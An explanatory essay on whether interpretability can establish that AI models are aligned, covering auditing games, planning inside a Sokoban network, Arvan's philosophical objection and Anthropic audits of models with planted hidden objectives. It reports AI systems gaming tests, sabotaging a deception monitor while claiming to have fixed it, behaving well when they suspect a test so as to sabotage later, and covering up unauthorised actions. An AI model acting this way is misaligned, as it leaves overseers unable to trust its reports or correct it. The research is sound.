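Olah's team at OpenAI was measuring its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to work out the alteration from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Olah hoped that researchers who could do this reliably could also catch alignment problems. The team was also developing ways to compare two models and describe how their concepts differed, which a developer with monthly updates would need.

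Hubinger said the second chance works as long as the system isn't trying to deceive the tools. The 2019 argument was therefore strongest for systems that had picked up the wrong goal by accident and didn't try to hide it. Ordinary testing can often catch those systems too.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim Olah would like to establish. Machine learning researchers normally measure averages over a sample, but this claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the sample. Olah suggests finding the complete set of a model's features and going through them. Nobody can go through all possible prompts, but a list of even a billion features is short by comparison. If researchers could show that no combination of features on the list would produce a deliberate lie, they would have covered every prompt.

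The list might not be enough. A model has to represent what is true and what its listener believes in order to lie, but it also needs to represent both to teach well. Researchers would probably have to examine how the features interact, and there are far more possible combinations than features. Olah himself calls the idea vague and highly speculative, sees a significant chance that it won't work, and says it is very unclear how to define a "deliberate" failure.

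Amodei's version, from April 2025, is less absolute. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive and seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI scans before and after treatment. He also warns that training a model against an internal test could spoil the test.

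Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly that interpretability could diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He feared that this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

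The 2027 goal is easier to meet than Olah's, since a scan that finds most problems can still miss some. It is also hard to verify, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems to compare with the scan's results. Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

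In November 2025 Hubinger added a reason to expect internal evidence to stay useful for longer than behavioural evidence. A more capable model can get better at acting aligned in tests, but it isn't clear that it gets any better at not thinking about what it is doing. He considered current models pretty well aligned. He thought their misbehaviour was easy to catch because they wrote out their harmful reasoning and researchers could provoke them with invented scenarios.

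Hubinger expected this to change, especially if developers train models on long projects such as running a business. Money and influence help with almost any such project, so the training would favour models that seek them. A model that had developed its own long-term goals would have a reason to appear aligned until its release. Once it appeared aligned, training that rewards good results would no longer push its goals in any particular direction. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this path a 20% to 25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and in 2025 it still worried him most.

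Capable models could also become harder to interpret if their concepts become alien to people. In 2019 Olah guessed that this would happen above roughly human level, though the concepts would stay crisp. Up to that level, he expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, because better models seemed to have crisper concepts. Hubinger replied that AI-assisted overseers might cope with alien concepts. He may be right, but those overseers would then need auditing too.

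### Why a partial account might not be enough

A partial account can show that a model has a harmful mechanism if it happens to cover that mechanism. Showing that a model has none is harder. Suppose the developers who began with a 10% chance that their model had harmful aims audit its internals and find nothing. If the audit detects harmful aims in 60% of the models that have them, the chance falls to 4.3%. If it detects them in 90%, the chance falls to 1.1%. To reduce the chance to about 1 in 9,000, the audit would have to miss only one such model in 1,000.

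Explaining 95% of a model's computation does not give an auditor a 95% chance of finding a fault, because the unexplained 5% probably contains a disproportionate share of rarely active mechanisms rather than a random sample of the computation.

Auditors can sometimes verify one property of ordinary software without examining the rest of the program. To show that a calculator never sends email, they only have to check that it has no network access. Transformers have few internal barriers that would make this possible. Every layer can read whatever earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so auditors who want to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving them may have to account for nearly everything in it. Developers can instead restrict the model from outside, for example by not giving an agent an email account. This limits the harm the agent can do whatever its aims are,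 but it also makes the agent less useful and doesn't reveal its aims.

Supporters of full explanation also think it would help make future systems safe. Developers may find that a training method makes today's models safer without knowing why it works, in which case they can't tell when it will stop working. If they understood the reason, they could check whether it still applied to the next model. Supporters admit that every existing explanation scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so for now they measure progress with weaker tests.

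Like Olah, the Alignment Research Center wants a complete explanation so that it covers inputs nobody has run, but it doesn't require people to understand that explanation. This avoids the limits of human memory, but the explanation must still cover everything in the network that matters.

### Why a complete account might be out of reach

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a model of about a terabyte briefly enough for a person to understand. They recommended starting from a model's high-level properties and working down, as scientists do with other complex systems.

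Olah anticipated both points in *Interpretability Dreams*. He hopes features come in families, which would make a huge number of them manageable. For example, Anthropic found neurons in language models that seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 10,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, a reader could learn one rule instead of 200,000 facts. Large databases are understandable for the same reason. How much families would simplify the explanation of a language model is an open question, and they won't simplify much in the parts that store unrelated facts.

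Olah thinks that starting at the top makes it too easy for researchers to find what they are looking for. An image network may have a neuron for dog heads in one layer and, in the layer before, only neurons for snouts, fur and eyes. A researcher who trains a probe on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog detector there, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog very well. This does no harm if the researcher only wants to know whether the picture contains a dog, but confusing a concept with what usually accompanies it could matter a great deal when checking whether the model represents "I am deceiving the user".

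According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead", and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. One difficulty is that researchers can't check their account of a large model against a known correct one, so they rely on indirect measures, each of which can mislead. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned habits and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Deception might well be among the cleaner mechanisms, since it takes some skill, but this is a guess.

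A supporter could weaken the aim from explaining everything to answering any particular question about a model, given enough time. This is a smaller concession than it looks, because to be sure of the answer, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. For example, nobody could reliably answer a question about the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 without knowing about their backups. The supporter could weaken the aim again and settle for answers that are usually right, but this is close to what critics of the full aim already recommend.

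Critics also object to holding behavioural evidence to a standard that internal evidence doesn't meet. Both kinds have deep flaws, and on this view neither will provide near certainty about a system much cleverer than its auditors, so it makes sense to combine them. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of models with harmful aims and an internal audit misses 40%. If they miss them independently, only 12% of these models pass both, and the 10% chance of harmful aims from the earlier example falls to 1.3%. If instead the audit misses every harmful model that the behavioural tests miss, 30% pass both and the chance falls only to 3.2%.

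The value of a partial internal method therefore depends both on how often it fails and on whether it fails in different cases from the other methods. Olah raised a related worry about using AI to audit AI, which is that some ways of making such audits trustworthy would probably cause them to fail together with other safety measures. Amodei agrees with the critics that understanding need not be complete, but disagrees with them about interpretability's prospects. He writes that the race between interpretability and AI is not all-or-nothing, and that every advance makes it easier to find problems.

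### Predicting thoughts in advance

Both sides need a way to tell understanding from a plausible explanation made up afterwards. In October 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, demanded that people who understand a model be able to predict its thoughts. In November testingthewaters proposed a milder test, based on whether people can learn more about what a model will do from an explanation than from just reading the prompt.

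Some existing work passes a test like Yudkowsky's on a small scale. Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that their model would miscount brackets in long lists, and it did. In the best-known result on a commercial model, however, Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude not to plan its rhymes and learned only from their experiments that it does.

A critic of the full aim might answer that detecting a danger doesn't require predicting it, since smoke alarms work without any theory of how a fire will spread. But manufacturers can test smoke alarms on real fires. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by models in truly real-world conditions, so researchers could test their detectors only on models they had deliberately given a fault. They had to extrapolate from those tests to judge how well a detector would do on a fault that arose by itself.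 A theory that predicts thoughts would give more reason to trust that extrapolation than a detector's record on artificial cases.

### Google DeepMind turns to partial methods

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that over the previous year it had moved away from attempting near-complete reverse engineering of networks. In what it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a measurable task to stand in for it (a proxy task). They then try simple methods before complicated ones. The team says that this approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it doesn't mind what people call it.

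Nanda opened a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests no longer measured what they were meant to, and interpretability researchers partly repaired them by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, without needing to know how the rest of the model worked.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders led it in the same direction. It had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would make any activation readable. It judged progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but seemed highly unrealistic. The scores did improve, but the team could not tell how a somewhat smaller error affected what the tool could do. It thinks it would have learned much more, and faster, from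 tasks with a clear outcome.

Google DeepMind says that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. It doesn't call the full aim useless, and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Its decision is therefore better evidence about what will be useful soon than about what is eventually possible.

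Several people objected in the comments. One doubted that anyone can foresee the use of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The same commenter said that much of the AI safety field seemed to have given up on solving the problem. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people sincerely expect such improvements to reduce the risk from AI substantially. Hendrycks made the opposite complaint to the first critic's, that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021.

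*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that internal methods take more effort than reading a model's outputs, yet under the new approach they have to beat it on the same tasks. Work then survives only if it raises a score, whether or not anybody understands the model better as a result. The danger is real, because a detector that scores well on today's models could fail on tomorrow's without anyone knowing why. Google DeepMind has a partial answer. It accepts a proxy task only if success would convince researchers that they had come closer to the underlying goal, and it leaves room for projects that start from curiosity. A team could also choose a task that rewards understanding, such as predicting a model's unusual mistakes before running it.

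### Anthropic changes its priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team's main project had been a long-term attempt to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had put more effort into research that it expected to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying how models work at levels of abstraction other than single features and circuits.

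One reason understanding is proposed as a test of alignment is that models are writing down less of their thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who rely on outputs and written reasoning may therefore miss more problems, so Anthropic wants monitors that read a model's activations.

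Outside the laboratory, Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and organisations and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to act. Lindsey's team now puts significant effort into answering these questions. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, because alignment training often generalises poorly.

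These are reasons to hurry, but they don't imply that a full explanation is impossible. They also support the claim that good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. Anthropic now has a greater need for evidence from inside its models, but it puts less effort into explaining whole models than it used to. The incidents let researchers try their tools on misbehaviour that nobody planted. But investigators start with a known act and look for its cause, which is easier than searching a model for harmful tendencies that it hasn't yet acted on.

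The change is compatible with Amodei's target for 2027, since a team could learn to detect most problems without explaining most of the model. But it leaves more of the search for complete explanations to others, including the Alignment Research Center, some researchers at OpenAI and people at Goodfire. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. During the talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

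## Whether a known mechanism reveals a system's goals

Suppose researchers had a full mechanistic explanation of a chatbot whose users talk to it for much longer than its developers wanted. The explanation might not settle whether the chatbot aims to keep people talking, because "aims" can mean several things. Calling the chatbot misaligned would also require knowing what the developers intended.

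### Three meanings of "goal"

In the clearest case, the chatbot contains a search. It considers several replies, estimates how long the conversation would last after each, and sends the one with the highest estimate. The goal is then a quantity that the network computes and uses to choose between replies. An inspector would look for the estimates and the step that compares them, then test the finding by reversing the comparison, which should make the chatbot choose replies that end conversations quickly.

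Alternatively, the chatbot might just have habits, such as flattering people and ending every reply with a question. These prolong conversations, but nothing in the network represents conversation length, so there is no single quantity to reverse. An inspector would have to find the habits one by one and work out their combined effect when real people respond to them.

The difference matters in new situations. If users grew tired of flattery, a chatbot that uses a search would try something else, while one that relies on habits would keep flattering them and drive them away. A search with a bad goal is more dangerous than habits because it can find harmful methods that nobody has seen it use.

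The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a meaning of "goal" that does not depend on the mechanism. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. For example, people predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen because they assume it wants to win. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. An inspector would therefore compare possible goals by how well they predict what the system does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a formal measure of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues, and warn that a system that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach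 it.

Both versions of the chatbot want to keep people talking, in Dennett's sense, as long as that description predicts their behaviour well. Once users tired of flattery, the description would stop predicting the behaviour of the chatbot with habits, and only someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted this.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes a systematic way to get from mechanisms to goals, called "thought logging", in which one system takes the facts about another system's algorithm and lists that system's beliefs, desires and similar states over time. He calls this highly nontrivial, and says it may also need facts about the system's environment. For example, an agent's algorithm might amount to "do what the account holder asks", while a database outside the model determines who the account holder is.

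### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The clearest evidence of a search inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Two teams studied networks with a design called DRC. The networks learned the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn more points, and nobody gave them a model of the game or a planning method. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that corresponds to the squares of the board.

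Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the network's activations at each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed these predictions.

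Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped some that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves.

They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. At each square of the short route, they added the direction in activation space that their probes associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the first step along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size. The table shows the range of success rates across the three layers.

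| Intervention | With the probes' directions | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Make the player walk the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Make the player push a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, so the evidence is the large difference between the columns. The network also still got the boxes onto the targets after the researchers changed its route. If it had only memorised sequences of moves, disrupting one would more likely have left it stuck.

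Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the algorithm in a similar network. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 held the plan. For example, a high value at one square in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 58%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41%.

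The weights show how the plan forms. The network first marks a direction on squares next to boxes and targets. It then repeatedly extends each mark by one square, strongly in a straight line and more weakly round a corner. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can replace it. When the researchers forced the values at some walls to be positive, the network planned a route through a wall. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the other.

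### What the Sokoban network values

Training gave the network 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box on a target, and took away 0.1 for every move. The penalty for moves should teach it to prefer short routes, and it usually chooses them. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan channels contain nothing that measures a route's length. Short routes normally win because plans grow at a fixed speed, so a short plan connects a box to its target first.

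The researchers used this mechanism to make the network choose badly. They built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote both into the network's activations at the start, leaving out the last two squares of each. Both plans reached the target at about the same time, and the network chose the 13-square route because that plan arrived with a stronger activation. When the researchers left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short one.

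The three meanings of "goal" lead to different descriptions of this network. It searches for routes that end at the targets, but it favours short routes only because of how the search works. An observer would say that it wants to save moves, and that description would predict its moves in nearly every ordinary game. Someone who knew the mechanism could predict when that description would fail.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Their evidence for the search is strong, and they found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. But their account is incomplete, because they could not label 21 of the channels and don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another.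 Moving an obstacle slightly can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

The design also made the work easier, because the activations line up with the board and the researchers knew in advance that any plan would be about boxes and targets. Someone looking for an unknown goal in a language model would have neither advantage.

### Goals that arrive in the text

A network trained to play Sokoban has much the same goal in every game, whereas a language model's goals come from its prompts. The same language model can fix a bug and then plan a holiday without any change in its weights. The weights may contain little more than ways of adopting goals from text.

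Some of those goals belong to characters. If a user asks for a story about a thief, the model may work out how to get into a vault, and an inspector might find something much like a search for a way in. That would be the thief's plan and wouldn't show what the model does when it manages somebody's money. The inspector would need to know what makes the model take on a character and what stays the same across characters.

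An agent can also pick up goals from its own notes. If it writes "finish moving the database by Friday, whatever it takes" and a later call to the model treats this as an instruction, the goal is in a file, and an inspector who looked only at the weights would not find it. With a full explanation of the model, an auditor would know which goals it adopts in response to which texts, but would still have to show that no text the model is likely to read leads it to adopt a dangerous one.

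Arghal and colleagues studied a goal of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a maze written out as text, told it to reach a goal square, and let it reason in writing before each move. They used probes to recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, including the model's position and the goal. Before the model reasoned, its activations contained more of the layout and plans reaching several moves ahead, but afterwards they were mostly about the next move. Someone who inspected the activations only after the reasoning might have concluded that the model hardly plans. Arghal and colleagues only read activations, whereas Bush and colleagues also changed them, so the GPT-OSS-20B findings are weaker evidence that the model uses what the probes found.

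In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The prompt never told it to collect keys for their own sake. The model might have a weak goal of collecting keys, might have picked up a habit from the many texts in which keys are useful, or might have misread the maze. The behaviour fits all three explanations, but they predict different things in a maze where picking up the key does harm.

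A model's stable goals may also be a poor guide to its mistakes on long tasks. Anthropic had models attempt the same problems repeatedly and measured how consistent their mistakes were. The mistakes became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and larger models were not reliably more consistent. A system that competently pursued one wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time, so the inconsistency makes a hidden goal a less likely explanation of these failures. It also means an auditor who knew a model's goals could still be surprised by what it did.

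### A fully understood system in an unforeseen case

An inspector who knew a system's exact goal would still have to compare it with what the developers intended before calling the system aligned. The intended goal is clear for a system that plays Sokoban, because everyone agrees that the boxes belong on the targets. It is less clear for general assistants, because their developers can describe much of what they want only in vague terms, such as "helpful" or "harmless".

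Suppose a photo storage company uses an AI agent to handle requests. Its developers tell it to delete a customer's photos promptly when asked. Researchers understand the agent completely. It checks that a request comes from the customer's account and then deletes the photos, and it has no other aims. A man schedules a deletion for the end of the month and dies a week before. His family asks the company to keep the photos, but the agent deletes them on schedule.

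Nobody disputes what the agent did or why. One developer thinks the agent was right, because the man had made his wishes clear. Another thinks the rule was meant for living customers, who can change their minds. Neither had considered the case before, so there may have been no intention for the agent to match. More interpretability research wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the developers still have to decide what the agent should do.

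The problem gets bigger when a system serves many people. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, points out that human values depend on context and often conflict between individuals and cultures. The survey also reports that models often answer the same moral question differently in different languages. A full explanation could show how the language affects the answer, but it would not establish which answer, if either, counts as aligned.

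Developers could try to specify how a system should extend their values to new cases. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how philosophers extend concepts such as "knowledge". They compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and revise either when they conflict, until the two fit together. A system could follow the same method, but philosophers who use it still reach different conclusions.

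A simpler option is for the system to ask. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* argues that misalignment arises partly because one party knows things the other doesn't, and that communication in language is highly valuable for aligning their values. The photo agent might have known before any developer that the man had died. If the developers had told it to ask about unusual cases, an inspector could check whether it had a mechanism for recognising them. The developers would still have to decide what counts as unusual, since an agent that asked about everything would be useless.

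Knowing a system's mechanism can reveal clear violations even if nobody can say what perfect alignment would be. If the photo agent secretly kept copies of what it claimed to have deleted, for example, the developers would agree that it was misaligned, whatever they thought about the dead man's request.

### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2024 that researchers can never reliably establish what a language model has learned. He summarises the argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A model that seems to have learned to tell people the truth might instead have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity, and then to lie. Everything it does before then fits both rules equally well.

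The argument adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined fits the rule "emeralds are green". They all fit "emeralds are green if first examined before 2030, and otherwise blue" equally well. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. All the evidence about a model, including evidence from its internals, covers a tiny part of the situations it could face.
2. Infinitely many misaligned rules fit that evidence as well as the aligned rule does.
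3. Researchers can therefore never show that the model has learned the aligned rule, and it has far more probably learned a misaligned one.

The first premise is true of behavioural tests. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a similar point and gives it as a reason to develop other methods, including interpretability. Arvan, however, thinks interpretability has the same flaw.

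The premise is only partly true of internal evidence, because a model's weights are not a sample of its behaviour. Like Hilton's model that waits for the year 2032, a model that will lie once it has power must already contain a mechanism for detecting when its condition is met. A model that simply tells the truth doesn't need one, so someone who fully understood the weights could tell the two apart today.

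However, researchers often learn what the weights do by running the model on examples, and then Arvan's objection applies. The attention head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku read years is a real case of Goodman's puzzle, because the examples researchers traced fitted a broader rule than the one the head follows. The names researchers give to features can mislead them in the same way. A feature that was active on every true statement in a test might represent "true" or "what most people believe".

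### The comparison with ordinary software

If the argument worked against every kind of evidence, it would also apply to ordinary software and computer chips. A commenter makes this point in *do infinite alternatives make ai alignment impossible*, a LessWrong forum discussion of a similar argument. In 1994 a flaw in how Intel's Pentium chip divided numbers led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Nobody can test a divider on every input, because two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, which would take about 10²² years to check at a billion per second. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design is correct.

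The commenter's other example is the programming language Rust, whose compiler checks a program's text and rules out a class of memory errors that programmers used to look for by testing. In both examples, people established something about untested inputs by examining the mechanism.

The divider example is a good reply to the claim that such knowledge is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can get it for a language model. Engineers designed the divider to be understood, and everyone agrees on the right answer to a division. Nobody designed a language model's weights to be understood, and the specification is much vaguer than "divide correctly". The commenter says that alignment is much harder, and that Rust grew out of a paper published in 1987 but became a realistic choice for most projects only in the last ten years.

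### Why counting alternatives is not enough

Arvan's second premise is true as a matter of logic, but it doesn't follow that misalignment is probable. Infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. Suppose the chance that a model has learned to start lying after n years is 0.001 / 2ⁿ. Over all values of n from 1 upwards, these chances add up to

0.0005 + 0.00025 + 0.000125 + … = 0.001

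A model could be misaligned in infinitely many ways, but the total probability that it is misaligned could still be small, for example one in a thousand. The actual probability depends on which rules training tends to produce.

Training can strongly favour one rule over others that fit the same data. The network that learned to add modulo 113 saw only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. There are about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ ways to assign answers to the remaining pairs, and only one is entirely correct. An assignment picked at random would almost certainly be wrong for nearly all of those pairs, yet the network learned to add.

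The person who started the LessWrong discussion anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that people can trust simple explanations of nature, such as the rule that gravity works every year, but think that training can have complex and unintended consequences. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns a few plausible alternatives, not an infinite number. For example, "write code that passes the automatic checks" is about as simple a rule as "write correct code", and training may well produce it. An inspector who knows which alternatives are plausible can look for them.

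Arvan concludes that people can make AI behave acceptably only in the way they make one another behave, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. These measures may be sensible, but his argument undermines them too. All the evidence that an AI system responds to punishment also fits the rule "respond to punishment until a particular moment, then ignore it". If people can trust that evidence because the simpler rule, "respond to punishment", is more likely, they can also trust some of the evidence from tests and from inside the model.

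## What audits of models' internals have found

Nobody has a complete explanation of how a large language model works, so auditors rely on partial ones. They usually test for something narrower than alignment, such as whether the model has a particular hidden aim or recognised a particular test. Researchers can score an audit if they planted the fault themselves, but a company auditing a model before release has no known answer to check the results against.

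### A model with a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran an auditing game like the one Olah's team had used at OpenAI. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Some teams could only question the model, while others could also examine its internals.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted it. They first trained the model on text that included documents about an invented paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower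 scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Noticing that the model put chocolate in a banana bread recipe was not enough to win the auditing game. The auditor had to discover that the model did such things because it expected reward models to score them highly. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this game depended crucially on access to the training data, where a search for "reward model" leads to the invented paper describing the fault. Training data is unlikely to contain such a paper when a fault arises by accident.

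People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave it to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one success in just four runs, so the agents probably tended to make the same mistakes or failed to pick out the right answer from the pooled findings.

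Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning, but their contributions are hard to separate. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented paper, but failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search those documents.

Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to review many transcripts. A commenter noted that the behaviours it missed included two of the more dangerous, deliberately doing poor research and writing code that passes only particular tests.

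### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model is a small sample for comparing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or invented documents, then trained the models not to confess. The stronger of their two methods for this reduced confessions from about 9% to 1% for models trained on conversations, and from 51% to 2% for those trained on documents.

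An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in about 37% of runs. The best tools raised this to over 50%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the replies, without using the audited model's internals. The scoring was generous, since an agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

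One model gave gushing feedback only to people who worked at Anthropic. An agent got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced messages from people who said they worked there. When the agent sent these messages back, the model gushed, and the agent identified the behaviour.

Internal tools helped in fewer cases, but sometimes they helped a great deal. The best was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, agents succeeded 88% of the time with the oracle and never without it. On a harder version, a sparse autoencoder showed that features for AI governance were active even on generic prompts, so the agent knew what to ask about.

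The ranking partly reflects how well the agents used their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the necessary evidence, and found that agents often failed to benefit from tools that passed this check. Agents tried a good tool five or ten times and then went back to chatting, or followed false leads. Sometimes they observed the hidden behaviour but didn't recognise its importance. A better auditor might learn more from the internal tools.

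Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on example conversations were much harder to audit than those trained on documents, so the percentages are weak evidence about faults that arise by themselves. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests another approach on the same models, comparing a model with its earlier version. One of its methods isolates the main pattern in how the weights changed. This suits a fault introduced by a short stage of training. If a fault developed gradually throughout training, auditors would have no clean earlier version to compare against.

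### Finding saboteurs from their behaviour

Anthropic has also tested its usual audit of new models, using only behavioural evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

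Bowman identified all five correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitors AI systems for deception. The saboteur made the functions that detect deception return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the program. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but the evidence was hard to find among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

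The researchers had not trained the saboteur models to hide from an audit. When one of them received a suspicious request, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust for later sabotage, and then it refused. Without that written reasoning, the transcript would have counted in the model's favour.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

This was already a concern with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's deception rate was low partly because it recognised tests.

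Anthropic looked for this recognition by comparing the model's features at different stages of training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing them with steering made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model, covers both scripted traps and longer conversations with an auditing agent.

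Suppressing the features a model uses to recognise tests can reveal misbehaviour that it would otherwise avoid in them, but can't easily show that the model has good aims. If the model still behaves well, it may have good aims, or it may recognise the test through features the researchers didn't find.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a tool that made it possible to repeat the experiment with recognisable words instead of features. The lens turns the activations at one point in a model into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains how to construct it.

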